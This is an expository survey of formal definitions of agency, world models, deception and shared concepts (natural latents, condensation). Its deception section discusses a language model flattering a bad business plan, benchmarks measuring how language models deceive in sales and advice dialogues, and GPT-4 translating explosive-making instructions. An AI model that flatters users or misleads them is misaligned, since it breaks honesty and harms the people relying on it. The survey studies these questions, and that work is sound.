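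Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice that move at the same time, each observing the other's decision, which puts a loop in the causal graph. We can remove the loop by dividing time into steps, since a mouse can respond only to a move that has already happened. Each mouse still has to predict the other, and the computation needed to find their best strategies can grow exponentially. This is a serious practical problem, but a quantity that is hard to compute can still be well defined.

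Their best objection is about how finely to describe goals. A mouse running toward cheese is also running toward food and something yellow. We could tell these goals apart by offering the mouse bread or a lemon, but no behavioral test can distinguish two goals that would lead it to act the same way in every situation it could face.

Looking inside the system doesn't automatically solve this, because systems with different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers given the raw weights identified a network's task no better than chance. But a network's weights determine everything it does, and we can find out which task it learned by running it, so the result shows only that these classifiers couldn't extract the information from the weights.

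### Four choices behind every verdict

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from an account on which an agent has four properties, and argue that deciding whether a system has any one of them requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. Together these choices make up a *reference frame*.

| Property | What we have to choose |
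|---|---|
| It is separate from its surroundings | Where to draw its boundary |
| It is the source of its own actions | Which causal variables to include |
| It has goals | What makes a goal meaningful |
| It adapts what it does to its inputs | Which changes in behavior count |

When a person uses a stick, we can define the agent as the person alone or as the person and the stick together. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what their method finds depends on the choice of variables. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C behaves as if its goal were 20°C, and a utility function that is zero everywhere fits any behavior. A policy that always gives the same response to the same input counts as adaptive if any change in output is enough, but not if the policy itself must change.

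Abel and colleagues describe the argument as philosophical, and leave a formal proof and an exact definition of a frame to later work. They also suggest a reply: choose the frame that best predicts or explains the system. Another reply is that dependence on a frame doesn't make a concept unsound, since a car's speed also depends on one. However, physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, and there are no such rules yet for agency.

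Frame dependence also doesn't explain all of the disagreement. MEG and the causal definition give different results for the thermostat even if we agree on its boundary, the relevant variables and its goal. This is because MEG depends on what the thermostat does, while the causal definition depends on what it would do if the heater worked differently.

### From behavior to a model of the world

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* conjectures, but does not prove, that under suitable assumptions behaviorally goal-directed systems are also mechanistically goal-directed. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove the narrower result that an agent with a wide enough range of abilities must have learned how its environment works.

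They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its probabilities don't change, and that every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the current state and doesn't choose at random. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, we can then calculate an estimate $\hat P$ from the agent's policy alone, with

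$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For example, if $P$ is 0.7 and $n$ is 101, the error is at most about 0.065 for a perfect agent and about 0.092 for one that is half as successful.

The proof estimates probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when pushed. The agent succeeds if it presses a red button and the door then opens at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or if it presses a blue button and the door then opens more than $k$ times. A perfect agent presses blue when $k$ is 6, because the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times. It presses red when $k$ is 7, because the door has a 62% chance of opening at most seven times. The switch to red at 7 gives the estimate 7/10.

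The theorem doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't learn anything useful about the size of any single probability from even an optimal agent of this kind. For instance, if the agent prefers pushing a door to pulling it, we learn almost nothing about how often pushing works. The competence assumption, however, may be stronger than necessary. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error still shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ as they mastered longer goals.

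### Extensions and a challenge from 2026

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided $\delta$ is below 1/2. At 1/2 the method fails, because an agent that picks the red or blue button by tossing a coin always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and we learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough for agents that don't randomize.

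Surprisingly, the theorem still holds if the agent can't see the state of the world, because the goals refer to the hidden states. After choosing a button, the agent can move at random until it happens to reach the door, so it only needs to know which outcome is more likely. It might even succeed without realizing it. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent doesn't have to know the underlying world.

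In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge the assumption that an agent is competent at every goal. They prove that if an agent chooses deterministically, using only the current state and the goal, and isn't optimal, then for any $\delta$ below 1 there is some long enough goal at which it does worse than the assumption allows. This result doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which fixes a maximum goal length in advance, and it doesn't cover agents that remember what they have done. But it suggests that uniform competence is a poor description of real systems.

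Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time. For each transition that passes, they prove an error bound that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ when $\delta$ is 0. They also show that a model built from the agent's behavior can be wrong outside the certified parts. But their certification procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can only certify what an agent knows about an environment we already understand.

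### The lookup table

Richens and colleagues describe learning a competent policy as "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model. We can calculate the model from the policy and use the model to plan a policy. But this doesn't make being an agent equivalent to containing a model, since a weather simulator contains a model but pursues no goal. The theorem also shows only that the policy encodes the model. As Richens and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

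A lookup table can satisfy some definitions of agency but not others. Suppose someone who knows the environment perfectly works out the best action for every goal at every stage and records only the answers in a table. The table meets the theorem's conditions with $\delta = 0$, so we can recover all the probabilities by querying it. It also gets the maximum MEG score for any goal with a unique best policy. But it fails a mechanistic definition because it does no searching and contains no separate model or goal. It fails the causal definition too, because its entries would stay the same if the actions had different effects, although the table and its author together would pass.

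Such a table would be enormous. By Cifuentes's count, an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has very roughly $2^{400}$ goals with two steps and two alternatives, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But this doesn't show that any real system with these abilities must plan, because the proof by Richens and colleagues uses only about $n$ goals for each probability, and a table for those can be small. It needs one entry for each choice of button and, for each state, one entry with the way back to the door.

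The automata suggest that a stronger theorem would need to include a limit on size. We can't tell from a machine's answers alone whether it is deterministic. But if it correctly picks out the strings with a 1 in the tenth place from the end and has fewer than 1,024 states, it can't be deterministic. A comparable theorem about agents would prove that no table or set of rules of thumb below a certain size could achieve a certain range of goals. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* lists a version of this as an open question, namely how much "cached optimization" rules of thumb can hold.

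## Do the definitions of deception agree?

The definitions agree about ordinary lies, but not in general. One family requires the deceiver to cause a false belief intentionally. Another requires a misleading signal that benefits the sender, whether intentional or not. The third measures how much worse off the listener is. No two of these families are equivalent, although equivalence theorems exist for some of their parts.

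### Intentionally causing a false belief

Traditionally, philosophers have held that to deceive people is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief. In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues adapted this to AI systems, and Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate their definition. An agent $S$ deceives an agent $T$ about a statement $\phi$ if

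1. $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision,
2. $T$ believes $\phi$, and $\phi$ is false, and
3. $S$ does not believe $\phi$.

The setting is a *structural causal game*, a causal graph that includes several agents' decisions and utilities. Belief and intention both depend only on behavior. An agent believes $\phi$ if it acts as though it had observed that $\phi$ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that $\phi$ is false. Roughly, it intends an outcome if it would be just as willing to act differently if that outcome were guaranteed.

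For example, suppose a signaler is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaler knows which. It defends or retreats, and a target sees its choice and decides whether to attack. The target wants to attack only a weak signaler. The signaler gains 2 if the target doesn't attack, and 1 for doing what suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). The signaler's best policy is to defend whether it is strong or weak, and the target's best response is to attack only if it sees a retreat.

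A weak signaler gets 2 if it defends and 1 if it retreats, because retreating would provoke an attack. If the target were certain not to attack, retreating would get it 3, so the weak signaler defends in order to prevent an attack. The target acts as though the signaler is strong, and would attack if it observed weakness, so it falsely believes that the signaler is strong. The signaler meets the third condition, oddly, because it defends whatever its type and so has no belief about its own strength in this behavioral sense. It therefore deceives the target.

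### Misleading signals that benefit the sender

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signals of *Photinus* females, then eat the males that respond. This looks like deception, but fireflies probably have no intentions about anyone's beliefs. In 2010 Brian Skyrms gave a definition of deception that doesn't require such intentions. In his account, a signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if the sender uses it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense.

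In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, the philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis accept the general idea of Skyrms's definition but not its details. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, and you lift the third and find nothing. Your probabilities go from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. One of the two remaining cups is also empty, and its probability has risen, so by Skyrms's definition you have been misled, even though you have only learned something true. Fallis and Lewis instead call a signal misleading if it makes the probabilities as a whole less accurate.

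Fallis and Lewis also object that Skyrms measures benefit by comparing the sender's payoff with what it would be if the receiver knew the truth. In one of their games, the sender gets 4 from a misleading signal and would get 0 if the receiver knew the truth, but would get 12 from a signal that reveals nothing. Sending the misleading signal might therefore just be a mistake. They want the benefit to explain why senders keep using the signal, for example because no sender could do better by changing strategy alone.

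Some definitions drop the requirement that the receiver lose out, because it excludes white lies. In *Altruistic Deception*, Birch (2019) agrees that a definition should allow for white lies but warns that some are too permissive, because they count useful but ambiguous signals as deceptive. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez similarly argues that Skyrms's definition counts some perfectly cooperative signaling as deception.

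### How much worse off the listener is

Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, measure deception by the listener's regret:

$$\text{regret} = E[\text{reward acting on prior beliefs}] - E[\text{reward after hearing the speaker}].$$

A speaker is deceptive if regret is positive and altruistic if it is negative. The reward can depend on how well the listener's choices turn out (*task regret*) or on how accurate their beliefs are (*belief regret*). Neither version includes what the speaker intends or gains.

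### Six cases

- *Plain lie.* A seller who knows that a basement is damp says it is dry. The buyer believes this and buys the house.
- *True but misleading statement.* The seller mentions the basement's fresh paint so that the buyer will assume it is dry. This works.
- *Failed bluff.* A poker player with a weak hand bets heavily. The opponent's probability that the hand is strong rises from 25% to 50%, but she calls the bet and wins.
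- *Mimicry.* A *Photuris* female attracts and eats a *Photinus* male, in a place where this mimicry is long established.
- *Honest mistake.* A seller wrongly believes that a basement is dry and says so. The buyer buys.
- *Trained to please.* A language model praises a bad business plan because human raters rewarded praise during training. The user believes it and invests.

| Case | Intentional definition | Signaling definition (Fallis and Lewis) | Belief regret | Task regret |
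|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lie | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| True but misleading | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Failed bluff | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mimicry | Depends on intention | No | No | Yes |
| Honest mistake | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trained to please | Depends on intention | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The poker player's opponent calls, as she would have if she had seen the weak hand. She therefore has no false belief in the behavioral sense, and task regret is zero. But the bluff has moved her probabilities away from the truth, and bluffing pays often enough to explain why players do it.

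Suppose the male firefly initially thinks there is a 90% chance that no female is there, an 8% chance of a *Photinus* female and a 2% chance of a *Photuris* one. If both kinds flash whenever they are present, a flash changes these to 0%, 80% and 20%. When the female is a *Photuris*, the flash has made the true state ten times as probable, so Fallis and Lewis conclude that it isn't misleading, though it was misleading when the mimicry was new. Yet the male would have been better off acting on his prior beliefs. Skyrms's definition does count the flash as misleading, because it also raises the probability of a *Photinus* female. Another of Fallis and Lewis's papers, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, gives a new account of what signals mean, on which mimicry does mislead and deceive.

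Applying the intentional definition to the language model requires knowing whether it would still praise the plan if approval were certain, and whether it otherwise acts as though the plan is good. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, avoids both questions by requiring only that a system induce false beliefs and benefit from the result. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that a similarly broad definition by Park and colleagues, which covers flattery, is useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model produced its output.

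### Disagreements about the parts

The case of an honest mistake shows a disagreement over whether deception is something that happens to a listener or something the speaker has to be responsible for in some way. This disagreement is about the concept of deception, so a better definition of belief won't settle it.

Other disagreements come from how the terms within the definitions are understood. The disagreement over the failed bluff depends on whether belief means acting as though something is true or assigning it a higher probability. The disagreement over mimicry depends on how we describe the states. If the only two states are "a female of his own species is here" and "there isn't one", the flash raises the probability of the false state from 8% to 80%, so it counts as misleading under Fallis and Lewis's definition too.

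The definitions also compare the listener's beliefs with different things. In the game with the weak signaler, both types defend, so the target learns nothing from a defense and the probability of strength stays at 90%. The signal therefore isn't misleading, and regret is zero because the target wouldn't have attacked anyway. But defending is deception under the intentional definition, because the target's belief is false. The economist Joel Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, uses a third comparison: a message is deceptive if another available message would have brought the listener's beliefs closer to the truth. Retreating would have revealed the weakness, so defending is deceptive under this definition too.

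### Two definitions of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proves a conditional equivalence for one of these parts. Its *subjective* definition of intention uses the agent's own beliefs and utilities. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. If he were certain to get the money anyway, not starting the fire would be at least as good for him, so he intends to get the money. If only the car's destruction were certain, he would still want to start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

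The *behavioral* definition depends on whether the agent would change its policy if the outcome were certain, and it doesn't use utilities. It is equivalent to the utility-based definition if the agent maximizes expected utility however the outcome is fixed, and keeps its old policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative. The proof relies on the old policy doing equally well when an outcome is fixed at the value that policy would have produced. The agent therefore switches exactly when fixing the outcome makes the alternative at least as good.

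Real systems may not meet these assumptions. Ward and colleagues found that GPT-4 would translate French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the behavioral definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user. It more likely refused because the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about.

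### Worse beliefs and worse choices

Other theorems connect the accuracy of beliefs to the quality of choices. In *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, Sobel (2023) calls one belief more *damaging* than another for a group of possible listeners if, in the true state, acting on it gives at least one of them a worse result and none a better one. For each of several groups, Sobel proves that this definition is equivalent to a matching definition of "more deceptive".

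| Possible listeners | Belief A is more deceptive than belief B if |
|---|---|
| Anyone deciding whether to accept an offer | A makes a bad offer look more likely to be good, or a good one less likely |
| Anyone with logarithmic preferences | A gives the true state a lower probability |
| Anyone at all | B is a mixture of A and certainty about the truth |

The first row is easy to prove. A listener accepts an offer if the probability that it is good is above a threshold, which depends on what they could gain or lose. If the offer is bad and belief A makes it seem more likely to be good than belief B does, some listener has a threshold between those two probabilities. That listener accepts under A and loses, but rejects under B, and no listener accepts under B but rejects under A.

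This explains the argument about fireflies. A male deciding whether to approach is like someone considering an offer, and the flash is deceptive by the first row because it makes a bad offer look good. The flash isn't deceptive by the second row, because it raises the male's probability for the true state. The second row matches Fallis and Lewis's definition if we measure inaccuracy with the logarithmic rule, one of the standard measures. If the listener could be anyone, neither of the male's two beliefs is more deceptive than the other.

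We can also make all the families of definitions agree by adding assumptions that settle every disputed part. Suppose a seller knows that a house's basement is damp. The buyer wants the house only if the basement is dry, and would reject it after hearing the truth or nothing. The seller cares most about a sale but would tell the truth if the sale were certain. We treat the buyer as believing that the basement is dry exactly when they accept, and count only benefits that the seller gets on this occasion. Under the intentional definition, the signaling definition and both regret definitions, the seller then deceives the buyer exactly when the buyer accepts. But these assumptions exclude honest mistakes, failed bluffs, and listeners who would have made the wrong choice anyway, which are most of the cases that caused the disagreement.

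### Five measures on the same conversations

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng et al., 2025) compared five measures of deception on the same conversations between language models. In each conversation, the potential deceiver was selling a house, giving nutrition advice, raising money for charity or bargaining over items. Another model scored the conversations, and 20 people rated how deceptive 60 of them were on a scale from 1 to 5.

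| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Deception count | Share of messages that the judge calls deceptive | 0.672 |
| Deception rating | The judge's average rating of the messages | 0.584 |
| Falsehood count | Share of messages with false information | 0.609 |
| Deceptive regret | How much the listener's beliefs change, in any direction | 0.738 |
| Belief misalignment | How much further from the truth the listener's beliefs end up | 0.788 |

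"Deceptive regret" here differs from the regret defined in 2024 because it also counts changes toward the truth. It still scored well, which is a reason to be careful with these correlations. With 60 conversations, a rough 95% interval for the top score runs from 0.67 to 0.87, so we can't be confident that belief misalignment is the better of the two. The listener was also a language model, so the beliefs weren't a person's.

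The measures don't even rank the types of conversation in the same order. On average, belief misalignment was highest in the charity conversations and lowest in the bargaining ones, while the reverse was true of the falsehood count. A charity worker may be able to mislead a donor without saying much that is false.

The study also measured the effect of instruction tuning, which usually includes training a model to give answers that people rate highly. Tuning raised the belief misalignment of Llama-3.1-70B from 0.20 to 0.67 when it was selling a house, but lowered it from 0.52 to 0.33 when it was giving nutrition advice.

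The 2024 study by Abdulhai and colleagues compared task and belief regret with ratings from 50 people. For house sales, the correlation was 0.34 for task regret and 0.67 for belief regret. Combining the two by regression gave 0.70, but regression would favor the combination even if the second measure added little. All the correlations were lower for nutrition advice and for small talk between colleagues.

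People can apply a single definition quite consistently, but their agreement isn't evidence that the definition is the right one. For *DECOR* (2026), two experts labeled 600 scenarios for invented facts, concealment and vagueness, and agreed on about 92% of responses. For *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), two researchers agreed on at least 90% of responses to software tasks, and the best AI judge matched the final human labels 94% of the time.

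The 2025 comparison can't show how much people care about what a speaker believed or intended, because none of its five measures tests either. An older experiment by Coleman and Kay, which Sobel describes, varied both. It used eight stories, one for each combination of whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker intended to deceive. All three affected whether people called the statement a lie, but the speaker's belief mattered most. The experiment was about lying, and people may judge deception differently.

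## Do rival theories of how agents form concepts agree?

Two recent theories, natural latents and condensation, agree in the exact case when the data has two parts. With three or more parts, every exact natural latent gives a perfect condensation, but not every perfect condensation gives an exact natural latent. Each theory also has theorems showing that any two of its own solutions are essentially the same.

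### Same predictions, different latents

A *latent variable* is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain data, such as the bias of a coin. Agents who make the same predictions can still use different latents. Suppose a coin is either two-headed or two-tailed, with equal probability. Two people each toss it, roll a die of their own, and report both results. Alice explains the reports with a latent that specifies only the type of coin. Bob uses a latent that specifies the type of coin and the first person's die roll. Their predictions are identical, so no data could favor one model over the other. If Alice's latent also included the second person's die roll, neither latent would determine the other.

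In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's, for example between a human and an AI. They connect this question to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

### Natural latents

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two observations, such as the two reports. A latent $\Lambda$ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions.

- *Mediation*: once we know $\Lambda$, the observations are independent, so $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
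- *Redundancy*: each observation alone determines $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

Alice's original latent meets both. Bob's meets only mediation, because the second report doesn't reveal the first die roll.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and both of their latents satisfy the mediation condition. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob has, if and only if hers is natural. Most of the proof's argument already appears in the coin example.

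1. Fix any value of Bob's latent. By mediation, the two reports are then independent.
2. If both coins were still possible, with probability $p$ for the two-headed one, there would be a $p(1-p)$ chance that the first report said heads and the second said tails. This never happens, so $p$ is 0 or 1. Bob's latent therefore determines the coin.
3. Conversely, $X_1$ itself meets mediation, because once we know $X_1$ there is nothing left for $X_2$ to tell us about it. The same is true of $X_2$. Bob could use either as his latent, so Alice's must be a function of both, which is the redundancy condition.

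If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so they differ only in how they label their values.

### A coin with an unknown bias

Exact natural latents are rare because both observations must determine some quantity with certainty, so Wentworth and Lorell allow small errors. In their example, Carol tosses a coin in two batches of 1,000, and the coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether most tosses in the first were heads. Their theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about this.

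However, the winner isn't a good natural latent. Coins with biases of 0.6 and 0.9 both favor heads, so the batches still depend on each other even when we know that heads won. The bias satisfies the mediation condition exactly, but no batch determines it exactly.

Wentworth and Lorell have used two definitions to handle such cases. A natural latent is *deterministic* if either observation leaves little uncertainty about it, so $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$ and $H(\Lambda \mid X_2)$ must be small. A *stochastic* one can remain uncertain, as long as a second observation adds little information about it beyond the first. Under the stochastic definition, the bias has an error of about 0.5 bits for each batch. The table compares it with three deterministic candidates.

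| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors, added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 bits | 0 | 3.9 bits |
| Winner of the first batch | 2.9 bits | 0.06 bits | 3.0 bits |
| Bias estimated from the first batch, in about 20 bands | 0.5 bits | 0.7 bits | 1.2 bits |
| Exact bias (stochastic definition) | 0 | 1.0 bits | 1.0 bits |

A drawback of the stochastic definition is that adding an unrelated die roll to a stochastic natural latent produces another stochastic natural latent with the same errors. Two agents could add different die rolls, and then neither agent's latent would determine the other's. The deterministic definition prevents this because no observation reveals the die roll.

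### From stochastic to deterministic

In the exact case, we can remove the irrelevant noise from any stochastic natural latent and get a deterministic one. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that something similar holds in the approximate case, and in *$500 bounty problem* they offered a reward for a proof. They published a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step. Lorell (2025) then repaired that step for a different measure of error, which left the original conjecture open.

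*Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) finally gave a proof, which Lorell produced with AI models in the proof-checking language Lean. For any two observations with finitely many possible values and any latent $\Lambda$, there is a deterministic $\Gamma$ with

$$I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Gamma) + H(\Gamma \mid X_1) + H(\Gamma \mid X_2) \le C\,\big[I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda) + I(\Lambda;X_1 \mid X_2) + I(\Lambda;X_2 \mid X_1)\big].$$

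The constant $C$ was 1,771. Contributors soon reduced it to 96, and one found that it must be at least 1.948. The converse is easy to prove because every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one whose errors are no larger. The two definitions are therefore equivalent, up to a constant factor, as tests of whether a pair of observations has a natural latent.

With a constant of 96, though, the theorem is not useful for Carol's coin. It guarantees a total error of at most 96 bits, while using no latent gives an error of only 3.9 bits. Each batch would need about $10^{58}$ tosses before the guarantee improved on using no latent. A constant near 2, which Lorell expects from numerical tests, would guarantee an error of at most about 2 bits.

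The theorem also depends on adding the errors together. A commenter wanted a version in which $\Gamma$ had no more mediation error than $\Lambda$, and only the redundancy errors could grow. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample. Take two fair coins that match three times out of four, and a latent that reveals the first coin 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. The mediation error is slightly lower than it would be with no latent at all, and the redundancy error is about 0.008 bits. Any deterministic latent with a mediation error that low has a redundancy error of at least 0.81 bits, 100 times as much. Making the original latent blank more often raises this ratio without limit.

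Wentworth and Lorell wanted the conversion so that they could mostly stop using the stochastic definition. Stochastic natural latents are easier to find in data, but deterministic ones have stronger properties. A March 2025 version of *Natural Latents* used the stochastic definition and gave a weaker guarantee, under which Alice might need added randomness to get her latent from Bob's. The September version uses the deterministic definition from the start, so the failure of the first conversion proof did not affect its theorems.

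### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, also from 2025, starts from a different problem, which is how to store information so that answering each question requires retrieving as little as possible. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory using the analogy of an information desk. Each notebook at the desk is tagged with one or more questions. When visitors ask a set of questions, a clerk fetches every notebook with at least one matching tag. The aim is to minimize the total amount of text fetched. The notebooks correspond to latents.

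In a small example from *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026), a fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. If the topic is animals, each of three words is cat or dog with equal probability. If it is tools, each is hammer or saw with equal probability. Each word carries 2 bits, one for the topic and one for the choice within it. The table shows how many bits the clerk fetches when visitors ask about different words.

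| Where the topic is | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated in a separate notebook for each word | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| In one notebook with all three tags | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| In a notebook tagged 2 and 3, and again in word 1's | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Lowest possible cost | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Only the second arrangement always achieves the lowest cost, which is the entropy of the answers. Formally, let $\Lambda_T$ be the notebook whose tags are exactly the set $T$. Notebooks can rely on others with all of their tags and more, because the clerk always fetches those too. The cost of a set of questions $S$ is therefore

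$$\sum_{T \cap S \ne \emptyset} H(\Lambda_T \mid \text{all } \Lambda_{T'} \text{ with } T' \supsetneq T).$$

A condensation is *perfect* if this equals $H(X_S)$, the entropy of the answers, for every $S$. Notebooks waste space if they contain information that the answers don't determine or repeat information that belongs in a more widely tagged notebook. Eisenstat proved that a condensation is perfect exactly when neither happens, that is, when the answer to any one of a notebook's tagged questions determines its contents, and notebooks depend on one another only through those with more tags. The theorem shows that two definitions within the theory are equivalent, one based on the space used and the other on structure.

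Perfect condensation isn't always possible. Suppose two answers are independent coin tosses and the third records whether they match. Any two of the answers are independent, so no two could share a notebook in a perfect condensation. Each answer would then need its own 1-bit notebook. Fetching all three takes 3 bits, although together the answers contain only 2.

### When two good condensations match

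Two perfect condensations can still have different notebooks. One clerk might record word 1 as 0 if it is "cat" or "hammer" and 1 if it is "dog" or "saw". Another might use 0 for "cat" or "saw" and 1 for "dog" or "hammer". We can't work out what is in one notebook from the other unless we also know the topic.

Eisenstat's correspondence theorem allows for this. For any set of tags, the notebooks that have at least those tags form a stack. Each stack in one perfect condensation determines the matching stack in any other. The proof repeats the argument about Alice and Bob. The answer to any one of the tagged questions determines the second clerk's stack. The first clerk's notebooks for different questions are independent once we know the notebooks they share, so anything that each answer determines on its own must be in the shared notebooks.

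If condensations are only nearly perfect, the match can be looser. According to *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026), the latents match one to one if their sets of tags differ enough. Otherwise, a small group of latents in one condensation determines each latent in the other. For example, we can summarize a random walk by recording its position halfway along, then halfway along each half, and so on. Someone else could choose different cut points, and we could estimate each of their positions from a few of ours. Eisenstat describes these results informally and says the definition behind them includes several somewhat arbitrary choices.

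Kirchner tried the cost measure on features extracted from small language models. On data with seven planted yes-or-no concepts, one standard extraction method achieved 86% of the possible reduction in cost. But Kirchner didn't test whether two low-cost representations contain the same concepts, which is the subject of the correspondence theorem.

### What carries over between the theories

An exact natural latent gives a perfect condensation, whatever the number of observations. The latent goes in a notebook with every tag, and the remaining details of each observation go in their own notebook. Mediation makes the amount of information read to answer a set of questions equal to the joint entropy of the latent and the answers. Redundancy means the answers already determine the latent, so this amount equals the entropy of the answers. An approximate natural latent adds at most the sum of its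 mediation and redundancy errors to this amount.

With only two observations, the converse also holds, because the notebook with both tags in a perfect condensation is a natural latent. With three or more, it can fail. Suppose words 1 and 2 are either both in English or both in French, while word 3 is always in English. A perfect condensation adds a notebook for the language, tagged 1 and 2. But the three words have no natural latent, because it would have to include the language, which words 1 and 2 share but word 3 doesn't reveal. The topic and language together meet only the weaker condition that any two of the three words determine them.

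The guarantees also differ in which agents they cover. Alice's natural latent is a function of any latent Bob might use that satisfies mediation, even a very wasteful one. The correspondence theorem applies to two agents who both condense well, but it covers many layers of concepts at once, including details that belong to a single observation.

Like Blackwell's comparison of information sources, both theories leave out how much computation is needed, so Alice's latent can be a function of Bob's even if nobody could compute that function in practice.

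The natural latent guarantee also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, and it can fail when their predictions diverge by a small amount. Suppose Alice thinks two strings of a million bits each are random and unrelated. Bob gives her view a 1 in $2^{50}$ chance of being right, and otherwise expects the second string to be a copy of the first. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from Alice's predictions to Bob's is at most 50 bits, but Alice's natural latent is empty while Bob's contains a million bits. This is an extreme case, since the two clearly expect different things, but it rules out a general theorem that a small Kullback-Leibler divergence guarantees similar latents.

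### Equivalence and uniqueness

The conversion between stochastic and deterministic natural latents is roughly an equivalence theorem, because it compares two definitions. A *uniqueness theorem* is about a single definition, and proves that everything meeting it is essentially the same object. For example, one such theorem proves that any two exact natural latents determine each other.

Neither kind of theorem implies the other. In the exact case, a pair of observations has a stochastic natural latent if and only if it has a deterministic one, but only the deterministic one is unique. Uniqueness also doesn't make a definition good. If we defined a concept as a complete copy of the data, any two concepts would determine each other, but the definition would be useless.

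If an equivalence theorem holds between two definitions, it doesn't matter which we choose. Adopting a definition can still leave further choices, unless a uniqueness theorem rules them out. For example, Flint's definition of an optimizing system has no rule for choosing the target. A proof that each system has essentially one suitable target would remove that choice, even if no rival definition agreed with Flint's.

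When a natural latent exists, it is the smallest latent that satisfies mediation, because every other latent that does so determines it. It is also the largest latent that satisfies redundancy, because it determines every other latent that does. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* derives approximate versions of both properties, along with uniqueness. So an agent that wants the least information needed to predict one observation from the other would end up with the same latent as an agent that wants everything it could learn from either observation alone.

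Both agents still have to divide the data into observations in the same way, and neither theory determines how. Kirchner treated each word position as a separate observation and found shared concepts in the opening words of children's stories, many of which begin "once upon a time". The same division yielded almost none in random passages from the web, where a word's position is only weakly related to its role.

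## Can a computer check that two formalizations say the same thing?

A computer can check a proof that two formal statements imply each other. But this doesn't show that they say the same thing, because any two theorems imply each other. This became a practical problem when researchers started using equivalence proofs to grade AI translations of mathematics and software requirements into formal language. To address it, they restrict which proofs count. They also need a correct reference formalization to compare each translation with, and in one benchmark about half of the reference formalizations were flawed.

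### What a proof assistant checks

Lean, the proof assistant used for the natural latents result in the last section, is a language for writing definitions, statements and proofs. *AIProver* (2026) explains that Lean represents a theorem as a type and a proof as a term of that type, and that a small trusted program called the kernel checks the proof. We therefore don't have to trust whoever wrote it. The kernel can check that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended.

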